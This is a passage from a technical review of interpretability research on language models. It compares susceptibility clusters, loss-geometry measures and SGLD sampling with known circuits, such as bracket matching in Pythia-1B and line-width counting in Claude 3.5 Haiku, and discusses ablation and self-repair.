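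The timing of the measurements makes this concern more serious. A susceptibility relates to the model's prediction of a token, which the model makes before reading that token. Gordon and colleagues measured the features at the token's own position, after the model had read it. A feature that only detects opening parentheses could therefore match a cluster of parentheses, however the model predicted them.

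Some matches also look accidental. One feature in layer 4 matches four clusters: consecutive newlines in legal documents, negations such as "don't", hyphens in dates, and line breaks in wrapped legal text. The two newline clusters might share a feature, but the other two have no obvious connection to them. C95 and C349, both clusters of function-call parentheses, match the same feature, while C81 has no match despite its almost identical description. The cluster of asterisks for italics has a match, but the two underscore clusters do not.

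Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the match rate, since a missing match may only mean that several patterns overlap on the same tokens. The match rate also differs from token agreement in the sense used for induction, because it involves no intervention. Two methods for finding patterns, applied to different models trained on the same text, often pick out similar tokens. This could be because the models have similar internal structure or because the patterns are conspicuous in the text.

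### Coherence in larger models

In a second validation, Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion weights. They rebuilt the graph for each model and measured the conductance of the original 510 clusters. It was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens.

This makes it unlikely that the clusters are accidents of one small model or one sampling run. But random sets are again a weak baseline. A random set of 976 tokens contains about one in 800 of the sample, so nearly all its connections lead outside the set. Any group of tokens with something in common should have lower conductance, including all the occurrences of one word. The evidence would be stronger if the original clusters also had lower conductance than groups of tokens matched for the current and preceding token.

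Clustering the larger models from scratch gave fewer groups. The count fell from 510 in Pythia-14M to 358 in the next model up, and ranged from 241 to 311 in the four largest. This happened even though the number of components rose from 32 to 410.

If each cluster marked a learned mechanism, larger models should have more clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in larger models, and that responses to more modes may blur the clusters together. These explanations are plausible, but they also mean that the number of clusters is a poor measure of how much structure a model contains.

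The result replicates the signal across models. It does not show which components matter or when a mechanism forms, so it provides neither component nor timing agreement. Gordon and colleagues did not ablate components to test a cluster or use activation patching. Wang and Murfet changed training data to alter susceptibilities, but not for any of the Pythia clusters.

### Random-network controls

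Tests of sparse autoencoders give reason to take seriously the possibility that similar clusters might appear in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on normal Pythia models and on versions with random weights. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, while others randomised these too.

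Heap and colleagues then had a language model describe each of 100 sampled features per autoencoder and judge, from the description alone, whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token received a fresh random embedding.

Features differed more between random and trained networks than their scores did. Most features in random networks were active on only one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while those in later layers of trained networks covered a wider range. The difference in scores was also larger in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, which Gordon and colleagues used for their matches. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may largely preserve, or even amplify, structure already in the text, but they do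 not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

In a related test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. This autoencoder's features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. The paper also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. Even a genuine match with an autoencoder feature is therefore limited evidence of a mechanism.

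Clustering can also appear without training. A LessWrong post on token clusters in transformers, *Part 1*, found that untrained control networks formed clusters faster than trained ones. It used different models and measurements, so we can't infer from it whether susceptibilities would also cluster without training.

#### The control that susceptibility clusters lack

Gordon and colleagues report no equivalent test with an untrained network. They ran a control on the trained Pythia-14M, using random noise around the trained weights instead of the usual sampling, which favours weight settings with low loss. The clustering algorithm then found 288 clusters, down from 510. These were smaller on average and contained a narrower range of tokens, and opening and closing quotation marks were no longer separated.

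The usual sampling revealed distinctions that noise did not, which supports the claim that the shape of the loss matters. But both versions used the same trained weights, so the control can't show which clusters depend on training.

The theory also leaves open whether an untrained network would produce clear clusters. Gordon and colleagues expect a model's response to a mode to be close to zero before the model develops any structure for that mode. But they standardise the susceptibilities before clustering, which scales weak responses up to match strong ones. Clear clusters could therefore still appear, provided the responses were not lost in sampling noise. Clusters containing a single token seem the most likely, given what Heap and colleagues found.

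The initial weights of the Pythia models are publicly available, so the control is feasible. The computation for Pythia-14M ran on 16 GPUs and took at most five days. A learned mechanism would not be needed to explain clusters that also appeared in the untrained network. Clusters that appeared only after training would be better candidates for ablation and patching, especially those that separate different uses of a token even when the preceding token is the same.

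## A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B compared with loss geometry

Gordon and colleagues found their clusters in Pythia-14M without a known circuit to compare them with. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) instead began by tracing a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B, then measured the shape of the loss around its components. They work at the University of California, Los Angeles, rather than at Timaeus, so this is an outside test on a mechanism other than induction. It tests quantities closely related to the LLC, which give one value per component at each checkpoint, but not per-token susceptibilities.

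### The task

Each prompt is the word "Brackets:" followed by a string of nested brackets. The main version uses four kinds of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so if the next token after `( [ ] {` is a closing bracket, it must be `}`. Counting the open brackets is not enough to determine which kind of closing bracket is correct.

The standard solution is a stack, a list that gains an entry with each opening bracket and loses its latest entry with each closing one. The latest entry determines which closing bracket is correct.

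Pythia-1B's top prediction was the correct closing bracket at 59.5 per cent of the 5,475 positions tested. This figure understates how well it matches brackets, because 31.0 per cent of its top predictions were opening brackets, which the rules usually allow. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86.0 per cent of the time. Ji and colleagues therefore also used a contrast score, which is the model's raw score for the correct closing bracket minus that for a randomly chosen wrong one.

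### How interventions established the circuit

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's running store separately. That makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each one, then started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until the contrast reached 80 per cent of its normal value. They used attention patterns, path patching and other standard tools to assign roles to 26 components:

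| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 0 MLP and all eight layer 0 heads | Encode the current bracket |
| 2 | MLPs of layers 1 to 5, heads 1:1, 2:1 and 2:5 | Update the stack |
| 3 | Heads 7:2, 7:4, 7:5, 9:4 and 14:1 | Read which kind of bracket to close |
| 4 | Layer 11 MLP | Convert the kind into a closing bracket |
| 5 | MLPs of layers 13 to 15 | Adjust the final prediction |

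To test these roles, they fitted 24 directions in the model's activations that represent the contents of the stack. Removing those directions from the outputs of the eight stack-updating components reduced accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent on 384 strings not used for fitting. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. In a similar test, they used three directions that represent the answer. Removing these from 15 components reduced accuracy to 39.3 per cent, while removing random directions barely changed it.

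None of this evidence used the geometry of the loss, so a geometric analysis could have contradicted it. The evidence for the stack is strong, but the boundary of the circuit is less certain. The 15 components in the answer test appear to include seven heads outside the 26. The description is also incomplete, because the model retained only 76 per cent of its contrast when Ji and colleagues kept just the fitted directions in the outputs of 24 components.

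Some components of the circuit also hurt performance. Removing the answer directions from any one of the last three MLPs raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The effects of some heads changed during training. On a version of the task with two kinds of bracket, head 7:4 helped at step 1,000 and head 7:5 at step 3,000, but by step 32,000 removing either one improved the contrast. Head 7:2 still helped at the end.

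### Fisher information as a baseline

Ji and colleagues measured every disturbance to the model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the disturbed model gives the same next-token probabilities as the original and grows as they move apart. Suppose we move all of a component's weights in a random direction, by a distance *r* relative to their typical size. The average divergence is then

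$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] = A\,r^2 + B\,r^4 + \cdots$$

The Fisher information matrix measures how steeply the divergence rises in each direction. *A* is half the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries and gives the average steepness. Ji and colleagues call *A* the Fisher trace. *B*, the quartic coefficient, describes the first departure from a parabola.

Fisher information is the right baseline for the LLC because researchers have long used it to judge which parameters matter, without relying on singular learning theory. If an LLC estimate only reproduces the Fisher trace, a much simpler measurement would have been enough.

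In theory, the LLC is closer to a count of constrained directions than to a measure of steepness. For a loss shaped like a parabola, the estimate is

$$q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{s\,\mu_i}{1+s\,\mu_i}$$

where each μ is the curvature in one direction. The setting *s* is the inverse temperature, which controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss, multiplied by the square of the sampling radius. When *s* is small, *q* is just *s* times the Fisher trace. When *s* is large, each sufficiently curved direction contributes about one half, however steep it is. Ji and colleagues call this the large-temperature count, although it is the inverse temperature that is large.

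They illustrate the difference with a model that has one parameter. Its output is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean *a*θ, and the trained value of θ is 1. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}a^2(\theta-1)^2$$

This is a parabola for every nonzero value of *a*, so the LLC is always 1/2. But the effect of setting θ to zero is *a*²/2, which can be as large or small as we like. With *s* set to 100, the measures are:

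| *a* | Effect of removing the parameter | Fisher trace | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0.500 |

Between the last two rows, the parameter becomes 100 times as important, but the count hardly changes because the data already constrained the parameter's only direction.

### Changes in steepness and changes in causal effect

Ji and colleagues computed the curvatures and the ablation effect of all 144 components at all 154 released checkpoints, using the same strings for both. They measured the ablation effect as the KL divergence caused by setting a component's output to zero. They chose their settings using six checkpoints, which they left out of the statistics.

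At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate ranked the components in roughly the same order as ablation did (rank correlation 0.64). But the estimate's rank correlation with the Fisher trace was 0.997, so at these settings it was measuring the steepness of the loss.

For each component, Ji and colleagues measured how the Fisher trace and the ablation effect changed between neighbouring checkpoints. They ranked these changes, removed what they could predict from the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, and correlated what remained. The median of these partial rank correlations was 0.51, and 97 per cent were positive. When they correlated the values themselves rather than the changes, the median after the same adjustment was only 0.15.

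Much of the agreement comes from a trend shared across the whole model. If we replace a component's own ablation effect with the median effect of all components, the correlation is 0.50, almost the same as with its own effect. If we use the effect of another component chosen at random, the correlation is 0.26. A component's own effect correlated better with the Fisher trace than the typical mismatched one did in 82 per cent of cases, so the trace carries a little information specific to each component.

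The Fisher trace also does not distinguish the circuit from the rest of the model, so no one could have found the bracket circuit from the traces alone. The median correlation was 0.56 for the 26 circuit components and 0.49 for the other 118. At the final checkpoint, head 13:7, which Ji and colleagues chose at random as a control, has a larger trace than 13 of the 16 heads in the circuit. The timing agreement is weak because steepness and causal effect tend to change together across the model.

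### Measures specific to a component

Two other measures depended less on the shared trend. One was the count. The other was the gain Fisher, which measures how steeply the divergence rises when we make a component's output slightly larger or smaller. The table gives median partial rank correlations between changes in each measure and changes in ablation effect:

| Measure | Own effect, all components | Own effect, circuit | Own effect, other components | Median effect across the model |
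|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Count, with *s* at one million | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

The gain Fisher follows a component's own effect under zero ablation almost perfectly. This agreement is less impressive because both measure the effect of shrinking the component's output, slightly for the gain Fisher and to nothing for zero ablation. It shows that a small ablation predicts a full one, which is useful because a small ablation keeps the model close to its normal state and needs no choice of replacement value. But the gain Fisher is much closer to an intervention than to the LLC, which depends on moving the component's weights in every direction. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation.

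The count follows changes in the components outside the circuit but hardly follows changes in the circuit itself, where a developmental signal would be most valuable. This holds for heads and MLPs separately. Ji and colleagues' explanation is similar to the one for the one-parameter example. They argue that once a component has joined the circuit, its effect grows along directions that the data already constrain.

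That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because the count's correlations control for the Fisher trace, while the trace's do not control for the count. The figure of 0.09 therefore shows that the count adds little to the trace for circuit components, but not how well the count would do alone.

The number of constrained directions in a component also depends on where the experimenter sets the threshold. In Pythia-1B, the count kept growing as *s* increased, roughly as *s*^0.6 between *s* = 10,000 and *s* = 1,000,000, because the curvatures range continuously from large to tiny. It would level off in a component with a clear division between constrained and free directions.

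The quartic coefficient did not follow ablation effects either, with a median correlation of −0.07 for changes. Where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, the quartic coefficient contributed a median of only 0.032 per cent of the count when *s* was ten thousand. In that region, an LLC estimate for a single component depends almost entirely on the Fisher information.

#### Whose weights changed

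A component's geometry can change because of weights elsewhere in the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined some weights from one checkpoint with the rest from a later one. Among the larger changes in the Fisher trace, the component's own weights accounted for about 21 per cent, earlier weights in the network for 35 per cent and later weights for 44 per cent. The late rise in the trace came mainly from earlier weights. A head-level signal can therefore change when an unchanged head receives different inputs.

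### Heads that share a job

The eight heads of layer 0 are an example of components that can replace one another. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the contrast by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects, but the trace sum's correlation with the effect of removing all eight was 0.03.

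For example, a model that computes *a* + *b* − *ab*, with both parameters trained to 1, outputs 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, while setting both to zero changes it to 0. Loss geometry also misses the parameters' importance if only one varies. With *b* fixed at 1, the output doesn't depend on *a*, so the loss is completely flat in *a*, and the parameters' effect appears only when both vary together.

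This is a problem for diffuse mechanisms, such as the one proposed for runs of spaces in the three-million-weight model, because measuring geometry one head at a time may reveal as little as single ablations do. Ji and colleagues also measured pairs of components, and their geometric measure of interaction correlated weakly with the extra effect of removing both, with a median correlation of about 0.15 for circuit pairs and 0.05 for control pairs.

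### Replication, natural text and units

Ji and colleagues repeated the measurements on the 26 circuit components and seven controls, using 128 new strings and new random directions. The median correlation between changes in Fisher trace and ablation effect was 0.55 on both sets of strings, and the traces followed almost identical paths. The result was therefore not an accident of the particular strings or directions. But the replication used the same model, training run and task, so it can't show that the result holds in other models, whereas the induction result was based on four separately trained models.

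The LLC estimate agreed less well with ablation on ordinary text containing brackets. At the final checkpoint, their rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was −0.18. The drop is hard to interpret because Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on such text and had only 177 closing brackets to test. Removing the stack directions also reduced accuracy on this text, from 83.6 to 58.2 per cent, which suggests that the model relies partly on the same mechanism.

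The agreement between geometry and mechanism also depends partly on how the experimenter measures distance between weight settings, and the theory provides no rule for choosing a measure. The main analysis measured each movement relative to the typical size of the weights. When Ji and colleagues instead disturbed all weights by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose substantially, to 0.86 on bracket strings and 0.56 on ordinary text. The disturbances also differed in overall size, so we can't attribute the improvement to the units alone.

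### The sampler problem

Most LLC estimates and all the susceptibilities discussed so far rely on SGLD, which is supposed to sample weight settings near the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues checked how far from the checkpoint the samples were.

They defined a region in which the model's predictions stay almost the same. Among other limits, the KL divergence could not exceed 0.02, and the loss could not change by more than 0.1. They then ran 48 chains at each setting, covering five components and the whole model at four checkpoints:

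| Sampler settings | Median movement, relative to typical weight size | Chains that ended inside the region | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, smaller step | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 |
| Standard, larger step | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 |
| Ji and colleagues' own SGLD sweep | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 |
| Very strong pull towards the checkpoint | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 |

The cause is the sampler's noise. If the pull is weak, the random steps spread each weight by about √(η*t*) after *t* steps of size η. For a single head in Ji and colleagues' sweep, 160 steps of size 0.000025 give a spread of 0.063, more than twice the typical size of a weight. At each step, the loss gradient moved the weights about 100,000 times less than the noise did. When the sampler moved all the weights of the final model this way, the model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the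 loss from guessing uniformly over its vocabulary.

The standard settings failed differently. They gave the loss more influence, and the sampler began to train the model on the sample strings. The average loss then fell below its starting value, so the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, although a true LLC cannot be negative.

Strengthening the pull keeps the sampler in place, but holding each weight within about a twentieth of its typical size takes a pull roughly 7,000 times the standard strength. A pull that strong overwhelms the loss, so the sampler returns only the prior, the distribution of weight settings that the pull and the noise would produce by themselves. The average loss over that distribution still measures steepness, but it can't be used to count constrained directions because the loss no longer affects which settings the sampler visits.

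Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the curvatures directly and testing random perturbations that stayed within the region. Estimates from the far-ranging samples in their SGLD sweep still tracked the formation of an internal representation of the distance to the last open bracket, with a median partial correlation of 0.46, while none of the local measures did. But changes in the two had a correlation of only 0.02, so this too looks like a shared long-term trend.

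### Earlier estimates in large models

The most extensive earlier LLC estimates are in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which covers whole Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Ji and colleagues' result does not apply directly to these estimates. Ji and colleagues tested plain SGLD, whereas Urdshals and colleagues used a preconditioned version, which adjusts the step for each weight, with different settings and only 100 steps for Pythia-1B.

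Preconditioning makes some sampling failures easier to notice. When *From Global to Local* (2025) estimated the LLCs of single attention heads, plain SGLD could give plausible but inaccurate values without warning, whereas the preconditioned version broke down visibly when the steps were too large. But a sampler can run smoothly and still move too far from the trained weights. Similarly, the running loss curves in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), a version of Hoogland and colleagues' study, reveal estimates that explode or fail to settle, but they don't show whether the model still makes the same predictions.

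There are also few exact values to check the estimates against. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which introduced the estimator, compared its results with exact values for deep linear networks, a simple kind of network for which those values can be derived from theory. For language models, the estimate depends on the estimator's settings. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the estimate for one trained model changed steadily with the logarithm of the pull strength.

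Urdshals and colleagues supplied an independent check. They rounded each model's weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, then recorded how many distinct levels the weights needed. In theory, a model with a higher LLC should need finer rounding. Over wide ranges of checkpoints, the relationship was almost linear, and the LLC accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation.

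This is good evidence that the estimates measure something real about whole models. It is weaker evidence that they measure it locally, because a rise of 0.5 in the loss is five times the change Ji and colleagues allow inside their region. The LLC and the required number of levels also both tend to rise as training continues, so they could fit a line closely without sharing a cause. Urdshals and colleagues list sensitivity to settings and a likely gap between the estimated and true LLC as their main limitations.

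After Ji and colleagues' study, we shouldn't assume that an SGLD estimate in a large model is local unless someone has measured how far the weights and predictions moved. The earlier estimates could be LLCs or responses to larger disturbances.

### The three-million-weight model

The same question applies to the small transformer, because Baker and colleagues sampled it using plain SGLD, with a pull strength of 300 and a step size of 0.001. With those settings, the pull and the noise alone would spread each weight by about 0.06. That would be roughly two and a half times the typical weight in Pythia-1B, but a small model can have larger weights and tolerate larger movements. Recording the KL divergence and how far the weights move during sampling would answer the question with little extra work.

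A bad result would not undo the agreement on induction, because the attention scores and ablations that researchers compared with PC2 did not depend on the sampler. But the theory of susceptibilities assumes weight settings close to the trained ones. If the sampler moved far from them, the signal would still be useful, but the theory would not explain why.

Gordon and colleagues' noise control in Pythia-14M showed that the loss influenced the clusters. But the loss also influenced Ji and colleagues' far-ranging samples, so its influence doesn't show that the Pythia-14M samples were local.

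### What carries over to susceptibilities

Susceptibilities use the same sampler as the LLC but measure how losses vary together rather than their average. A component could therefore have an uninformative Fisher trace and still respond distinctively to closing brackets. Ji and colleagues did not measure susceptibilities or look for token groups, so their mixed results are only indirect evidence against groups such as the closing brackets in PC3.

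Their use of Fisher information suggests a baseline for susceptibilities. If the samples spread symmetrically around the checkpoint and stay where every loss is close to quadratic, a per-token susceptibility depends only on the spread of the samples and the overlap between the curvatures of the average loss and those of the loss on that token. Researchers could calculate this overlap without SGLD and check whether it produces the same token groups.

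Pythia-1B would be a good model for this comparison because its bracket circuit is already known. Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the attention heads of two other Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, at a cost of about $2,000 and $5,000 per checkpoint, respectively. A similar run on Pythia-1B could test whether closing brackets form a group and whether the heads that stand out for that group are the ones that read the stack.

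## Line breaking: a formatting behaviour whose mechanism was found by other means

The bracket circuit in Pythia-1B came from a constructed task, with long strings of brackets and hardly any words. Line breaking, by contrast, is a formatting behaviour that models need for ordinary text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, predicts the end of a line in text with a fixed maximum width. The study did not use susceptibilities or LLCs, but an earlier method related to susceptibilities had already grouped such line breaks together in a much smaller model.

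### The task

Many emails, court rulings and source files have a maximum line width. The line "Four score and seven years ago our" has 34 characters, and adding a space and the next word, "fathers", would make it 42. If the maximum width is 40, a newline should come next, but if it is 45, the word fits.

A language model receives tokens without their lengths, and the text doesn't include the line width. To place a newline correctly, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and allow for the length of the next word, which it has not yet produced.

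Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### How the model represents and compares the counts

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over all tokens with the same character count, for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation among these averages. Within those directions, the averages lie along a twisting, helix-like curve, with neighbouring counts close together. The count is approximate. Classifiers trained to read it from the activations after the model's earliest layers were typically off by five characters. The model represents the line width on a similar curve, at the newline tokens.

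The curve lets an attention head compare the two numbers. A head sets the weight of an earlier token by multiplying a vector from the current token with a vector from the earlier one. If the model stored each number as a single value, the product would be 1,400 for 35 characters of a 40-character line and 3,500 for 35 characters of a 100-character line, although only the first line is nearly full.

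Now suppose the model stores a count *i* and a width *k* as angles on a circle, and the head rotates the count forward by a fixed offset δ. With θ as the angle per character, the product is

$$\cos\big(\theta\,(k - i - \delta)\big)$$

This is largest when exactly δ characters remain, whatever the width. Haiku uses more than two dimensions, which helps it separate neighbouring counts, but the principle is the same. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that rotate the count this way, so they attend strongly to the previous newline when the line is nearly full.

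One boundary head is not enough to determine the distance to the end of the line, because its output is similar at some very different distances, such as 5 and 17 characters. The model combines heads with different offsets, so their summed output differs even at distances where a single head's output is similar. Later layers represent the characters remaining and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary through this space separates the words that fit from those that don't with reasonable accuracy.

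### Interventions on the count

In one of several tests of this account, Gurnee and colleagues removed the character-count directions from the activations at one early layer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Removing the character-count directions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a newline.

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count instead of deleting it. In one prompt, the text stopped 42 characters into a line with a limit of 50, and the next word needed ten more, so the model should break the line. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the six count directions altered whether the model predicted a newline. A similar substitution for the number of characters remaining also worked. These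 substitutions provide more specific evidence than the ablation because they test whether the model uses the number in the expected way. However, they were demonstrated on only one prompt.

Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attend to the delimiter "@@" instead. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, which drew the heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

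### How many components share the work

Several heads count the characters together. Five in the first layer produce a rough estimate, and those in the second layer refine it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the five first-layer heads account for 93 per cent of the variation in the count, and that 11 heads across both layers account for 97 per cent.

Each first-layer head attends to the previous newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Together, the heads roughly multiply the number of tokens in the line by the average token length and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, so only their sum produces the curve.

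The boundary heads are in addition to these 11 and occur in groups of about three at several layers. A partly different set of heads measures the line width. The induction circuit in the three-million-weight model has at most five heads, even including the disputed current-token head. If runs of spaces also involve a counter, it might be spread out similarly.

### Evidence from other models and tasks

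Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, looked for the same mechanism in open models and found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing its three main directions sharply increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random directions did not.

However, their results show that the helix is only part of the explanation. They fine-tuned the model to break lines more accurately, which reduced its average error from 13.5 to 4.6 characters and made the helix slightly more regular. When they copied the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement depended on other changes.

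The mechanism's location also varies. In Gemma 3 4B, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), the curve is clearest around layers 18 to 22, but intervening on the count directions has a stronger effect in layers 0 to 5. So the layer where a representation looks clearest may not be the best place to test whether the model uses it.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found what seems to be a related countdown mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which uses it for tasks such as writing a sentence of a set length.

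The evidence is weaker for brackets and indentation. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) could read the indentation level from the activations of three models with about 94 per cent accuracy. For bracket depth, accuracy was at least 99 per cent on the training examples but only 53 to 57 per cent on new ones, so the bracket classifiers had probably learned shortcuts. Replacing the relevant directions made both quantities harder to read, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether it changed the models' predictions.

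In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed the mechanism as it formed in a small transformer trained to break lines at a single fixed width. Accurate line breaking began abruptly, as the counting curve appeared. Removing the count directions had no effect early in training and did more damage as the curve developed. During the transition, the loss briefly had a direction of negative curvature, along which it curved downwards on both sides of the current weights. This signal in the loss coincided with the formation of a known mechanism, but it is neither an LLC nor a susceptibility, and the model had only one task to learn.

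### The earlier gradient cluster

Two years before the Anthropic study, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, 2023) tried to divide a language model's behaviour into separate skills. They chose 10,000 tokens that Pythia-70M predicted correctly, with a probability above about 90 per cent.

For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, which lists how quickly the loss on that token would change as each weight increased. They reasoned that if two predictions depend on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. The similarity of tokens *i* and *j*, with gradients *g*, is

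$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}\right)$$

The similarity score is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. A standard algorithm then sorted the tokens into 400 clusters. Gurnee and colleagues point out that one cluster contained newlines in fixed-width text.

Michaud and colleagues warned that the clusters offered examples of skills to study but did not show how those skills worked. They also said it was probably unrealistic to assume that each token depends on a single skill. Most clusters contained predictions of one particular token, so a cluster of newlines is not surprising, but the fact that these newlines came from fixed-width text is more informative.

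#### Why the link is encouraging

The clustering algorithm had no information about line widths or character counts, yet it grouped examples of a behaviour that has a complex mechanism in at least one model. A cluster of formatting tokens can therefore reflect more than a superficial regularity in the text.

The Anthropic study also shows the value of finding candidates with an unsupervised method. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism by training classifiers and patching activations, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They succeeded after examining features from a sparse dictionary, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, which suggested what to measure. Interventions then confirmed the mechanism.

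#### Why it does not test susceptibilities

Gurnee and colleagues found the mechanism without using the gradient cluster. The cluster did not identify any heads, and they worked on a different and much larger model. We don't know whether Pythia-70M counts characters. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which used lines of 150 characters, Pythia-160M predicted only 36.1 per cent of newlines correctly, compared with 63.8 per cent for Pythia-410M. A smaller model might use a cruder cue, such as the number of tokens since the last newline.

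Gradients and susceptibilities also measure different things. In the earlier comparison of susceptibility with ablation, tokens P and Q had losses of 0.1*v*² + 0.2*v* and 0.1*v*² − 0.2*v*, and both had a susceptibility of zero. Their gradients at the trained value are 0.2 and −0.2, which point in opposite directions. The tokens therefore have a similarity of 0, and Michaud and colleagues' method would separate them even though their susceptibilities are the same.

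It is also unclear how much the later discovery adds. Haiku breaks lines accurately, so it had to have some mechanism for doing so, whether or not anyone had clustered its tokens. This is also only one cluster out of 400, and we notice it because researchers happened to study the same behaviour later.

Pythia-14M allows a more direct test, because one of Gordon and colleagues' susceptibility clusters consists of line breaks in wrapped legal text. Experimenters could look for an internal character count in the model and check whether changing it affects the predictions in the cluster. If the model had no such count, the cluster would need another explanation.

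### Why removing one head may show little

Removing one of several heads that share a task may barely affect the result, as with the layer 0 heads in Pythia-1B. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a similar case in a model that answers questions about images. Removing 21 heads together changed some of the model's answers, but for 85.5 per cent of those answers, no single head's removal was enough. In another model, one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect, so the degree of sharing can vary greatly between models.

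Other components can also make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a layer compensating after an attention layer was removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same when they replaced the outputs of individual heads in several models, including Pythia-1B. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but replacing its output lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

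The compensation was incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, which is another reason not to expect ablation effects to match susceptibilities token by token. Rushing and Nanda also found that perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation came from normalisation, the step that rescales the activations to a standard size. Removing a head often makes the summed activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains without any need for a backup head.

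#### A measured example

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured compensation in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads, known as name movers, help the model predict "Mary". The correct name normally scores 2.57 higher than the other name, and removing all three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, or about 11 per cent.

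Earlier work had identified eight backup heads for this task. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head separately. An experimenter who tested only the three name movers would have badly underestimated their importance.

#### Backups or counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the backup heads are already active and working against the main signal before the main heads fail, whereas the usual explanation is that they are dormant until then. Suppose a head adds 2 to the correct answer's score and a later component subtracts half of whatever that head adds. The net contribution is 1. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1, even though nothing has switched on.

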